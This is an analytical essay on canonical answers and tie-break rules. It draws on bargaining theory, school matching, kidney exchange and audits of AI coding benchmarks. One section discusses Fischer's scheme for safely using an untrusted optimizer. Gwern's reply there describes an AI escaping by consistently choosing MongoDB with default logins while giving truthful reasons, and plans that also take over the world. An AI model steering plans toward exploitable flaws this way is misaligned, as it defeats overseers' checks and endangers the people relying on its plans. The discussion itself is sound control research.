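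The least-norm rule also doesn't help on the ring, where the valid set isn't convex. The midpoint of {1,4} and {2,5} would put half a station at each of four sites, which isn't a valid placement. All three valid placements, written as rows of zeros and ones, have the same sum of squares, so the rule can't choose among them.

### Two reasonable ways to bargain

The economist John Nash found a rule in 1950 that doesn't depend on units. It applies when parties can reach different agreements, each with a payoff for everyone, and get a known fallback if they don't agree. The rule selects the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over the fallback. If two people are splitting the 10 units and would otherwise get nothing, the product is xy, which is largest at (5,5). Halving the unit for y doubles every product, so the rule still selects the same agreement.

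Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out the four axioms from which Nash derived the rule:

- no other agreement makes someone better off without hurting anyone;
- if the situation is symmetrical, so are the payoffs;
- changing the units or zero point of anyone's payoffs doesn't change the agreement;
- if some agreements become unavailable but the chosen one remains, it is still the choice.

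Nash showed that his rule is the only one that satisfies all four axioms. This seems to be what a canonical answer needs, since anyone who accepts the axioms has to accept the result.

However, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, found another set of four axioms that also leads to exactly one rule. They objected to Nash's last axiom. Under his rule, a party can lose when more agreements become possible. In an example from *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017), adding possible agreements changes the payoffs from (0.7, 0.7) to (0.8, 0.65). Kalai and Smorodinsky instead required that new possibilities never hurt a party if the others' best possible payoff stays the same. Their rule gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

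Kıbrıs compares the two rules in an example where the European Union and a candidate country negotiate a tariff t between 0 and 1. Both get 0 if the talks fail. The Union's payoff is 1 − t and the candidate's is √t. Nash's rule maximises (1 − t)√t, which gives t = 1/3. Each side's largest possible gain is 1, so Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule sets 1 − t equal to √t, which gives t ≈ 0.38. Each rule follows from defensible axioms and gives a unique answer, but the two answers differ.

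Further argument hasn't settled which axioms are right. Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution*, point out that with three or more parties, Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule can select an agreement even when another would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. No rule for that many parties can avoid this while being symmetrical and monotonic in Kalai and Smorodinsky's sense. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) rejects Kalai and Smorodinsky's idea of fairness for a different reason, arguing that a fair deal between two parties divides the gains equally or according to power. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) presents both rules as ways for agents to divide a surplus, and notes that people have proposed others.

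Neither rule depends on the units of the payoffs, but someone can still manipulate both by misstating the payoffs. In the tariff example, the payoff √t represents a candidate that dislikes risk. If the candidate pretends not to mind risk and reports its payoff as t, Nash's rule raises the tariff from 1/3 to 1/2, which the candidate prefers. An asker who wants a canonical design from such a rule would first need the payoffs, and whoever supplied them could influence the design.

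### Helping the worst-off first

*Leximin* makes the worst-off party as well off as possible, then the second worst-off, and so on. *Lexicographic Optimization* (Abernethy, Schapire and Syed, 2024) illustrates it with three options that give three parties (5, 2, 4), (2, 6, 3) and (8, 7, 1). The lowest values are 2, 2 and 1, so leximin eliminates the third option. The second-lowest values of the other two are 4 and 3, so it picks the first.

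They prove that leximin leaves exactly one answer if the set of possible outcomes is closed, bounded and convex. The proof again considers the point halfway between two supposed winners. In some problems, the leximin choice is also best by other measures of fairness. *The Price of Opportunity Fairness in Matroid Allocation Problems* (2024) shows that in a family of allocation problems, it has the lowest Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, among the efficient outcomes. An answer is harder to call arbitrary when several independent reasons lead to it.

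When the outcomes are separate points, as they often are in design, leximin can leave ties. On the original ring, every placement gives two towns a wait of zero and four towns a wait of ten minutes, so all three tie. After the bypass opens, leximin rules out {3,6}, because its four waits are all ten minutes and the other placements each have one wait of six. But {1,4} and {2,5} still tie.

Counting residents instead of towns might settle the choice. If towns 2 and 5 together have more people than either of the other two pairs, then {2,5} leaves the fewest residents waiting ten minutes, and leximin selects it on the original ring. Population is a better reason for choosing a pair than how the towns are numbered, but this method treats a ten-minute wait as equally bad for everyone. Leximin requires such comparisons between people, while Nash's rule does not.

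Rounding can also be a problem for a checker. Abernethy and colleagues show that for some sets of outcomes, the usual step-by-step method can end far from the true leximin answer even if each step has only a tiny error. A checker that tolerated such errors would give the answerer back some discretion. They also prove that tiny errors can't have this effect when the set is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. The valid sets of linear planning models, such as the European energy models, normally have this shape.

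### Who knew what when the rule was made

A sum of squares or a leximin comparison needs a sound scale, so it suits problems where the scale is a physical fact, as with the two wires, or where everyone affected accepts the comparison. Bargaining rules can work without a common scale, but the parties have to agree on the axioms before they see which tariff each set of axioms produces. Neither approach helps much on the original ring, with six towns of equal size. The county has to rely on a convention there, and the best it can do is adopt one before anyone knows whom it will favour.

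People can know in advance who a convention will favor, even if the convention is old. Feys mentions alphabetical order and a draw held before the tournament as common sources of outside information. Nobody knows who will benefit from the draw until it is held, but everybody knows that alphabetical order will always put Ashby ahead of Yarm. Similarly, the county may have numbered its towns a century ago with no thought of ambulances, but an official who now has to choose between "lowest number first" and "highest number first" can see exactly which towns gain.

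The county could instead settle the specification, the notation and the rule before drawing the town numbers in public. Taking the placement with the lowest number would give each of the three the same chance, and after the draw there would be one acceptable answer, the same for every answerer. The draw would work only if the answerer could neither influence nor predict it. It would also work only once, because everyone would then know which town was number 1.

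## How much is lost when an arbitrary tie-break decides?

A public draw or an alphabetical rule can settle where the ambulances go without regard to anything the residents care about. The loss depends on how much the valid answers differ in *unstated quality* (whatever matters to the asker but isn't in the specification) and on who would otherwise have chosen. A toy model gives a rough idea of its size, and school districts and kidney exchanges, which routinely break ties arbitrarily, provide some real data.

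### A model with invented numbers

Suppose n answers pass the check. Each has an unstated quality between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely and independent of the other answers' qualities. On average, the n qualities divide the range into n + 1 equal gaps, so the best answer averages n/(n + 1) and the worst averages 1/(n + 1). A helpful answerer who knows the qualities picks the best answer, and a hostile one picks the worst. A tie-break rule unrelated to quality picks an answer whose quality averages 1/2.

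| Valid answers | Helpful answerer | Tie-break rule | Hostile answerer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

With three valid answers, an arbitrary tie-break loses a third of the usefulness a helpful answerer would have delivered. With 99 it loses about half, because having more options lets the helpful answerer choose a better one but doesn't improve the tie-break's pick on average.

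On these figures alone, the rule is hard to justify. It loses exactly as much usefulness when the answerer is helpful as it saves when the answerer is hostile, so it helps on average only if the answerer is more likely to be hostile than helpful. The case for the rule depends on a hostile answerer being able to do something much worse than give the dullest valid plan.

Suppose, then, that a hostile answerer who gets to choose causes a harm L. Write M for the average result with a helpful answerer, m for the rule's average result, and p for the chance that the answerer is hostile. Letting the answerer choose gives (1 − p)M − pL on average. The rule does better when m is larger than this, which means

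p > (M − m)/(M + L).

With M = 0.99, m = 0.5 and L = 100, the threshold is 0.49/100.99, or about 0.5%. So if the possible harm is a hundred times the difference between the worst and best ordinary answers, a 1-in-200 chance of hostility is enough to justify giving up half the quality. The threshold is about 4.5% for a harm of 10 and 0.05% for a harm of 1,000.

All of this assumes that a hostile answerer can always find a harmful answer, that the asker can confirm which answer the rule selects, and that the answers' qualities are spread evenly. If the valid answers are nearly identical, like the soup cans, using the rule loses almost nothing. If one design in a hundred is a breakthrough and the rest are ordinary, the rule will pick an ordinary one 99 times in 100.

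The most important assumption is that harmful answers are rare in the valid set, because the rule picks them as often as they occur. If their share is f, the threshold rises by almost f. With L = 100, the threshold rises from 0.5% to about 1.5% if one valid answer in 100 is harmful, and to about 10.4% if one in ten is. Even if only one in 200 is harmful, the rule's average result drops to roughly 0, the value of the worst ordinary answer.

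In *How to safely use an optimizer*, Fischer (2024) relies on the same assumption for a related scheme, in which the asker accepts only a small random subset of the valid answers. Fischer argues that devising a plan to take over the world is incredibly difficult, so plans that complete the assigned task and also take over the world must be far rarer than plans that only complete the task. One commenter doubted this for very ambitious tasks, since a technology powerful enough to change the world's course could probably also take it over. Fischer accepted that limit, giving the example of asking the AI that runs a paperclip factory for 10^30 paperclips, which "will not go well".

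### When the rule favours a flaw

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, objected in the same thread that even modest plans are dangerous by default. In Gwern's story, someone asks an AI for a plan to cure cancer using rented cloud computers. They request dozens of versions, examine each one and find nothing suspicious. A day after they start, strangers are downloading a copy of the AI, because none of the plans included changing the default password on the database where the work was stored. The AI hadn't sabotaged the plans, since a good password isn't needed to cure cancer. In a case like this, almost every valid answer has the flaw, so no tie-break rule can help.

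Gwern then described a case where the choice does matter. The plan can use either of two equally suitable databases, MongoDB or PostgreSQL. By Gwern's account, MongoDB used to ship with default login details, a weakness that PostgreSQL's developers had fixed in the 1990s. An AI trying to escape only has to choose MongoDB every time, and it can give truthful reasons for each choice.

An alphabetical rule would also pick the weaker database every time, even without a hostile AI, because M comes before P. A coin toss would pick it half the time if the plans were otherwise identical and split evenly between the two databases. The model's average of 1/2 assumes that the order is unrelated to quality.

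Another commenter replied that Gwern had given the AI too much power. If only two randomly selected answers remain, the AI can choose between them, but it can't make the database the difference between them. This is a fair defence of Fischer's random subset, but not of a fixed alphabetical order, which applies to the database's name as it does to any other word in the plan. Fischer also thought this kind of security was much easier to handle, for instance by keeping the AI's own computer off the internet. That works for a flaw somebody has thought of, but the specification could also have addressed such a flaw.

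Choosing the shortest valid plan may be worse than choosing alphabetically. The shortest plan omits any precaution the specification doesn't require, such as changing the password, making a backup copy or adding a spare pump, because each one makes the plan longer. Alphabetical order might favour the safer product next time, but a preference for short plans tends to leave precautions out on every question. Missing precautions aren't a concern in mathematical proofs, for which Christiano first suggested taking the shortest.

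### Cedar, Birch and Ash

A hostile answerer could cost the rail region €90 million by proposing a series of defensible steps. A tie-break applied one comparison at a time can do similar harm without a hostile answerer. Suppose a town is choosing between three park designs, Ash, Birch and Cedar. Everyone agrees that Cedar is better than Ash, but Birch is so different that nobody can rank it against either. The town compares two designs at a time, keeps the better one, and uses alphabetical order when neither is better.

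The town starts with Cedar. Birch is neither better nor worse than Cedar, so the town breaks the tie alphabetically and switches to Birch. Ash is neither better nor worse than Birch, so the town switches again, to Ash. It ends up with a design that everyone considers worse than Cedar.

The winner depends on the order of comparison. If the town compares Ash with Cedar first, Cedar advances but loses to Birch on alphabetical order. If it compares Ash with Birch first, Ash advances but loses to Cedar on merit. If it compares Birch with Cedar first, Birch advances but loses to Ash. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the winner, even though each step follows a fixed rule.

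The town can avoid this by ranking all the designs before comparing any, in an order that respects every known preference. One way is to repeatedly choose the alphabetically first design that isn't known to be worse than another unranked design, and give it the next place. Ash is worse than Cedar, so the first choice is between Birch and Cedar. Birch ranks first, then Cedar, then Ash. The town then chooses Birch whatever the agenda. This works as long as the known preferences don't run in a circle.

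A formula can rank designs even when nobody can list them all, as with bridges or computer programs. In the rail example, the councillors could pick any rate in their range of €15 million to €30 million a minute, such as €22 million. Scoring the options at that rate would preserve every preference that holds across the whole range, and the councillors would need alphabetical order only to break exact ties.

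### A lottery number that acts like a priority

Many cities assign school places with an algorithm called *deferred acceptance*. Students apply to their first choice. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choice. A school may later drop a student it has kept if someone with higher priority applies. When the rejections stop, the match is *stable*, meaning that no student misses out on a preferred school that has a free seat or has admitted someone with lower priority.

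School priorities often leave many students tied. Boston's, for example, depend on where a family lives and which schools the siblings attend. The assignment algorithm needs a strict order, so cities usually break ties by lottery. Erdil and Ergin (2008), in *What's the Matter with Tie-Breaking?*, pointed out that this introduces "artificial stability constraints", because the algorithm then protects a student's place in the lottery as if it were a real priority.

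*Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth, 2009) gives a small example, retold here with names. Park, Hill and Lake are schools with one seat each. Dina wants Hill, then Park, then Lake. Eli and Farah both want Park, then Hill, then Lake. Hill gives priority to Eli, then Dina, then Farah. Park has no preference among the three, so it holds a lottery, which puts Dina first, Farah second and Eli third.

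Dina applies to Hill, while Eli and Farah apply to Park, which keeps Farah. Eli then applies to Hill and displaces Dina, who applies to Park and displaces Farah. Hill rejects Farah, who ends up at Lake. Dina is now at Park and Eli is at Hill, but each would rather have the other's seat. If they swapped, Farah would be no worse off, and neither school would violate a real priority. The swap is blocked only because Farah's lottery number at Park beats Eli's.

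The paper measures how often this happens in New York City's high school match, which its authors had helped redesign. It uses the lists that about 78,700 eighth-graders submitted for 2006–07 and runs the match with 250 different lotteries. On average, nearly 1,500 students (1.9%) could have moved to a school they preferred without harming any other student or breaking a real priority. About 630 of them would have moved up one place on their list, about 340 would have moved up two places, and the rest would have moved up further. Another 4,300 could have gained if the city had also overridden real priorities, but the tie-break didn't cause that loss.

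Every one of the 250 lotteries left some avoidable loss. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues also proved that there is always some order of students that leaves none, but finding it requires the preferences that a lottery doesn't use.

Erdil and Ergin had already published a fast way to find the swaps, but if the city carried them out afterwards, families would have a reason to lie. Suppose Dina's real order is Hill, Lake, Park. The algorithm sends her to Lake, Eli to Hill and Farah to Park, and nobody can gain without hurting someone else. But if Dina knows the city will arrange swaps, she can pretend that Park is her second choice. The algorithm will then give her Park, as before, and the swap will take her to Hill.

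This is an instance of the paper's main theorem. Whatever the tie-break, no method that makes honesty every student's best policy can improve on deferred acceptance for some students without hurting others. New York accepted the loss to keep students' incentive to be honest. Someone who demands a canonical answer similarly accepts a worse plan so that the answerer has nothing to manipulate.

The loss varies a lot between cities. In Boston's match for elementary schools, only about 6.5 students out of 2,900 could have gained in this way. The authors suspected that geography and transport gave Boston families a different pattern of preferences, but did not establish what kinds of preferences make the loss large.

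A lottery broke these ties, but a fixed order unrelated to families' preferences should lose about as much on average, because it ignores quality too. A well-informed chooser could achieve at least the gains in these figures, and possibly more, because the figures leave out every change in which one student gains a lot and another loses a little.

### One lottery or many

New York officials originally wanted each school to hold its own lottery, which seemed fairer because a student with a bad number at one school could still get a good one at another. Simulations by Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues helped change their minds. With separate lotteries, about 2,255 fewer students got their first choice than with a single lottery, although slightly fewer ended up with no place.

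Ashlagi and Nikzad (2020), in *What matters in school choice tie-breaking?*, found that the difference between a common lottery and separate lotteries depends on how popular the schools are. They used New York data from 2007–08 and counted a school as popular if more students listed it first than it had seats. Students who got into popular schools received, on average, choice number 1.83 on their list with a common lottery and 2.21 with separate ones, and their results were also more equal with the common lottery. At the other schools, the averages were almost the same (2.52 with a common lottery and 2.50 with separate ones), and results were more equal with separate lotteries.

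When each school runs a separate lottery, a rejected student gets a new number at the next school and so has a better chance of displacing someone there, who may then displace someone else. At popular schools these chains of rejection become long, and many students end up at schools lower on their lists.

Amsterdam started with a separate lottery for each school, and two families went to court because their children wanted to swap schools. The judge ruled against them, but the city adopted a common lottery the following year. In the New York data, Ashlagi and Nikzad found no pairs of students who wanted to swap under a common lottery, but many at popular schools under separate lotteries.

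Something similar could happen in a design with many undecided details. Breaking ties separately for each detail may leave two choices that would both be better if changed together. A single ranking of whole designs can avoid this if it respects the known preferences, as it did with the parks. This is only an analogy, since a bridge's components don't have preferences.

### Equally many transplants, different patients

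In a kidney exchange, a tie-break can leave the number of transplants unchanged and still matter a great deal to the people involved. These exchanges help patients who have a willing donor with an incompatible kidney. Two patients can trade donors if each is compatible with the other's donor. Software searches for the set of trades that gives the most transplants, and several sets may tie.

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) describes a case with three patient-donor pairs. The first pair can trade with either of the other two, but not with both, so one patient has to go without a kidney. Which one "depends on details of the solver", the program that searches for trades.

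To see what difference a deliberate tie-break would make, the researchers asked 100 people online which characteristics should count. The most common answers were age, health-related behaviour and general health. Another 289 people then chose between pairs of fictional patients. They chose a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94% of the pairs that included that patient, and a 70-year-old heavy drinker who had had skin cancer in 6% of the pairs that included that one. The researchers turned these choices into scores, which they used only to decide between equally large sets of trades.

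In simulations covering five years of daily matching, the standard program and the new one each matched about 61.7% of pairs overall. The standard program matched every type of patient at about that rate, while the new one matched the highest-scoring type nearly twice as often as the lowest. Almost all of the difference was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types, because the others usually found a match under either program.

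The standard tie-break loses something only if those preferences should count. If they should, the loss is large, but it doesn't show up in the number of transplants, which is all the program maximised. Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their scores in a real exchange, which would need input from doctors, patients and others.

They also replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which made very little difference. So a rough ranking of patients was enough in this case, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants a canonical rule that reflects the asker's values but can't put exact numbers on them.

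### The same answer again and again

Comparing single answers leaves out some losses that build up with use. Someone who dislikes an ordinary AI's plan can ask for another. In the model above, a person who recognises quality on sight and sees three randomly chosen plans can keep the best, which is worth 0.75 on average. If they ask for a canonical answer three times, they get the same plan each time, worth 0.5 on average.

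The asker could exclude that plan and take the next one in alphabetical order, but neighbours in such a list tend to be alike. The plan after the first MongoDB plan is probably another MongoDB plan.

When an arbitrary choice is repeated, it also disadvantages the same people each time. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical school with three free places and five applicants, including twins who will only come together. The school has four equally good ways to fill its places, since it can take the twins and any one of the other three, or all three of the others. Gurobi and CPLEX, two widely used commercial solvers, were run on this problem with their default settings. Both left out the twins "for no clear reason", whatever order the applicants were entered in, so every school that relied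 on either program for the same problem would turn the twins away.

Changing the order between rounds can sometimes prevent this. In *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026) studied exchanges that match patients repeatedly. They found that shuffling the pairs before each round reduced waiting times about as much as optimising for fairness did. Shuffling wouldn't have helped the twins, because the order of entry made no difference in their case.

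When many people ask the same question, a canonical rule also gives them all the same hidden flaws. Suppose 1% of valid pump designs have a fault that nobody has thought to test for, and a thousand towns each need a pump. If the towns choose independently, about ten will get a faulty pump, and the other 990 can help them. If they all get the canonical design, there is a 99% chance that no pump is faulty and a 1% chance that all thousand are. The average number of failures is the same, but a thousand failures at once may be far more than a hundred times as bad as ten.

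### A small change and a new plan

A slight change to the question can also change the canonical answer completely. Suppose the county with six towns on a ring road can afford a third ambulance station, and the rule is to choose the valid placement with the lowest town numbers. Stations in towns 1, 2 and 3 would leave town 5 too far from a station, so the county builds them in towns 1, 2 and 4.

Then the site in town 1 floods and the county has to abandon it. Only one station needs to move, since {2,4,5} and {2,4,6} both reach every town in time. But the rule now selects {2,3,5}, so the county would also have to close the usable station in town 4. If the site in town 1 later dries out, the rule selects {1,2,4} again and two stations have to move back, even though the existing placement still works.

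AI planning researchers call the similarity between an old plan and its replacement *plan stability*. In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) compared planning again from scratch with adapting the existing plan when circumstances or goals change partway through. Adapting kept more of the old plan and could also produce the new one more efficiently. They measured the distance between two plans by counting the actions that appear in only one of them. If we treat each station as an action, {2,3,5} is at distance 4 from {1,2,4}, while {2,4,5} is at distance 2.

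*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) gives military operations and warehouse automation as settings where outside events or the actions of others can make a plan fail during execution. Replacing most of the plan there disrupts everyone already following it. If the answerer is untrusted, anyone who had examined the old plan for hidden problems would also have to start over with the new one.

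The planners in these experiments weren't using canonical rules, so the results don't show how often such a rule would replace a whole plan. They do suggest a better rule, which is to choose the valid plan closest to the current one and use alphabetical order only to break ties. After the flood, {2,4,5} and {2,4,6} are both at distance 2, so alphabetical order selects {2,4,5}. The answer is still canonical if the current plan is part of the question. But it now depends on history, so two counties with identical roads could keep different placements indefinitely because their sites flooded in a different order.

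## What happens when a test accepts only one design? Evidence from AI coding

Anyone who knows that the lowest town number wins can work out which ambulance placement the county will accept. Some tests of AI coding systems have also accepted only one design, but this was accidental, and the AI wasn't told which one. The results of these tests give some idea of how much good work such a checker rejects and what it takes to make the requirement fair.

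### Tests written for somebody else's fix

The best known of these tests, SWE-bench, was released in 2023 and uses bug reports and feature requests that developers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. The AI gets the text of the request and the code from before the developers' fix, and writes its own change, called a patch. A program then runs two sets of tests that the AI never sees. The first set fails on the old code and passes with the developers' fix. The second checks that what worked before still works. The patch counts as a solution only if it passes every test in both sets.

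The first set of tests comes from the same code change as the developers' fix. Developers write such tests to confirm that their own fix works, and they have little reason to make sure every other good fix would pass too. So there are two specifications, the request that the AI reads and the tests that its code must pass.

OpenAI tried to remove the worst mismatches in 2024. It had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports a second check, covering the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests enforced particular details of the developers' code. In another 18.8%, the tests checked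 for features that the task description left out, and 5.1% had other problems.

One of the clearest cases involves Pylint, a tool that inspects Python code and can draw diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that the diagrams left out type hints, which are notes about what kind of value a variable holds, and asked for something like "a : String" in the output. The developers' fix included a new helper function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name. If a patch draws correct diagrams but gives its helper another name, or doesn't use one, the import fails before the tests check any diagrams.

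The user's complaint doesn't determine that name, so the condition is over-specified. It excludes good answers for reasons unrelated to what the user needed.

An unstated requirement also favours anyone who has already seen the answer. In a task from the web framework Django, the tests need a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2 supplied it anyway, and its written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. OpenAI found that this model had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible.

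### How much good work do strict tests reject?

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, and flawed tests are likely to be common among those tasks because such tests cause failures. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be about 16%.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimated how many of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified have tests that would reject some correct fixes. They gave two AI models each task's description and tests, and asked whether every correct fix by competent developers who hadn't seen the tests would pass. They flagged a task only if both models predicted that some correct fix would fail. On tasks whose status was already known, this method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified. The 30 best systems on the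 public leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

Flagged tasks might be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu also had an AI loosen the suspect requirements, typically by changing about 11 lines of test code. They then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new fix, and 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, even if the test wasn't too strict. When they loosened the tests for tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Some of the 61% must therefore be wrong, and they treat the extra 33 to 60 solved tasks per system as an upper bound.

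Some evidence suggests that the true figure is much lower. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked project maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts, to look at failed patches for 27 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one task. The sample is small, and passing a loosened test is easier than satisfying a maintainer. But the result is a reason not to assume that every patch that passed only after Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests was a good design.

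A few of the results suggest that an unstated requirement may exclude few answers. On four supposedly sound tasks, both AI models flagged an arbitrary detail that the tests required, such as the order of a list or the exact wording of an error message. Nearly all the top systems passed those tasks anyway. They made the expected choice without instructions to do so, perhaps because it is the usual one among programmers or because the fix was in their training data.

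### Putting the design in the question

An obvious remedy is to tell the AI what the tests check for. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI, takes this approach. Each task includes a description of the problem and a list of "requirements" that people wrote while looking at the known solution and its tests. If a test checks for a particular error message, a requirement gives the exact wording. Where necessary, an "interface" section names the functions that the tests will call.

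Their worked example comes from Open Library, a website that aims to have a page for every published book. The AI is asked to use Google Books as a backup source when Amazon has no data about a book. There are many ways to program this, but the requirements name a function, `stage_from_google_books`, and the file it has to go in. The interface lists more functions and classes, including one for workers that process lookups from a queue. The AI is therefore given much of the original developers' plan and mainly has to fill it in.

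Deng and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the tasks when given the requirements and interface, and 8.4% without them. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% with them and 8.2% without. They attribute the drop to narrow tests, which accept few of the more varied solutions an AI submits when it has more freedom. That probably explains much of the drop, but a list of requirements also gives the AI hints. The experiment therefore can't show how many of the additional failures were good designs with the wrong names and how many were incorrect solutions.

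When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. An independent audit of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks, published the next day, found that the requirements often went far beyond what an AI needed to know to pass the tests and prescribed details of the original solution that no test checked. The auditor called this "requirements inflation". An AI that followed these requirements would have to copy the original design even where the tests would have accepted a different one.

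The extra text did not fix the strict tests either. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, covers the 731 public Pro tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. In a separate review of the same 286, with five engineers per task, the engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation of it. In one Open Library task, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description called for a single space but the hidden test expected two, so an AI that followed the instructions would fail.

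Ganhotra (2026) observes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that the recommendation lasted five months. He also complains that OpenAI published its finding but not its verdicts on individual tasks, which makes the 30% hard for others to check.

### Does a fair test have to give the answer away?

A later repair of Pro suggests that it can sometimes be fair to demand one design without describing it to the answerer.

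For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), 23 engineers worked through the disputed tasks under a single rule. If a hidden test checks behaviour that the known solution adds, the instructions must state that behaviour, but not how the solution achieves it. In one task, a program had to report the name of a Mac application. Two AI systems followed the instructions and reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". The revised instructions state that the program removes the ".app".

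Unstated requirements of this kind were the main problem in 119 of the tasks they repaired. Most of the repairs are short additions giving an exact value, a piece of text, an order or a function's inputs and outputs. To check each edit, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the known solution wrote a program from the new instructions alone. The researchers kept the edit only if that program passed the hidden tests. They dropped another 22 tasks with unstated requirements, including those whose tests depended on how the original developers happened to write their code. Stating those requirements would have given the solution away.

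So the asker has to reveal whatever the checker requires. A file name takes only a sentence to state, but if the checker requires a particular program structure, the asker may have to reveal the solution. That is possible in a benchmark, where the solution already exists, but someone asking a superhuman answerer a question usually doesn't have one.

Stating the details doesn't seem to hinder capable systems. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the revised benchmark. The better instructions can't be the only reason for the high score, because the researchers had also fixed the grading software, discarded 89 bad tasks, and tested newer models than Deng and colleagues had. The score also doesn't measure whether the prescribed designs were any good. But it makes it implausible that an AI has difficulty following arbitrary details when they are clearly stated.

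An openly stated tie-break is fairer still, because the answerer can use it to identify the winner even if the asker doesn't know which answer that is. None of these benchmarks used such a rule. They measured the harm done by a hidden requirement, and the harm done by an open tie-break could be quite different. A system that knew the rule would no longer fail by guessing wrong, but it might have to deliver a worse program to comply.

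### Tests that let unfinished work through

The same benchmarks have also accepted many incorrect patches. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and reran 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or about 20%. In one task, a correct patch had to convert passwords to text, but the original tests only tried passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

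OpenAI's engineers picked weak tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of Pro tasks, more than twice the 4.1% from the AI-assisted review. Dan and colleagues discarded 33 tasks mainly for this reason. One task was to add a cache, which stores results so a program doesn't have to recompute them. Its tests covered only error handling, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would pass.

A test can be too strict and too lenient at once. If it requires a function called `get_annotation` but barely checks what the function does, it excludes most good designs and still leaves the answerer free to decide how the function behaves. This is the worst combination when the answerer is untrusted, because the function's behavior is the part that could do harm.

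Four of METR's maintainers, from three projects, also reviewed 296 patches by AI systems released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without knowing whether a human or an AI had written each one. METR concluded that they would have turned down about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others worked but were badly written. The AI systems had only one attempt at each patch, whereas a human contributor could have revised it after the first complaint.

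### Asking whether a maintainer would accept it

The AI company Cognition has made the maintainers' judgment the standard. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a benchmark in which maintainers spend more than 40 hours on each task, much of it deciding what would make them accept or refuse a patch. Some criteria are "blockers", and a patch that fails any of these scores zero. The others add to the score according to their weight. The grading combines several methods:

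| Question | Method | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Does the patch solve the problem? | Ordinary tests | A program |
| Does it solve a problem that has many possible designs? | An AI adapts the tests or the code so that they fit together, then the tests run | An AI, then a program |
| Does the project still build, and does it follow the formatting rules? | Standard commands | A program |
| Are the tests that came with the patch any good? | They must fail on the old code | A program |
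| Does the patch change only what it needs to? | Limits on files and size, sometimes a closer reading | A program, sometimes an AI |
| Is the code readable and in keeping with the project? | Comparison with a written criterion | An AI |

The second method addresses the Pylint problem. If a patch called its helper something other than `get_annotation`, the AI could change the name in the tests so that they would check the diagrams. Task authors also have to write a second valid solution that differs from their first, and if it fails, the criteria are too rigid.

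The grading is still strict. In one task, the maintainers of a C++ project wanted a function that would print every warning with "warning:" in front. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, but the patch failed a blocker because if somebody later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new destination. The Pylint tests also accepted only one way of writing the code, but here the maintainers have a reason for requiring it.

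Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blockers and puts more emphasis on things the AI should work out for itself, such as fixing the same bug in neighbouring code. The best system at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project adopted, partly because reviewers kept finding cases that the adopted change had overlooked. SWE-bench had used such adopted changes as its standard.

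FrontierCode gives up a checker that is simple and always gives the same verdict. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that grading against such criteria is subjective. Maintainers also disagree with one another. When METR mixed in human patches that the projects had already accepted, its maintainers approved only 68% of them, although they were working without some of their usual tools. Whether a patch counts as acceptable may therefore depend on which maintainer wrote the criteria.

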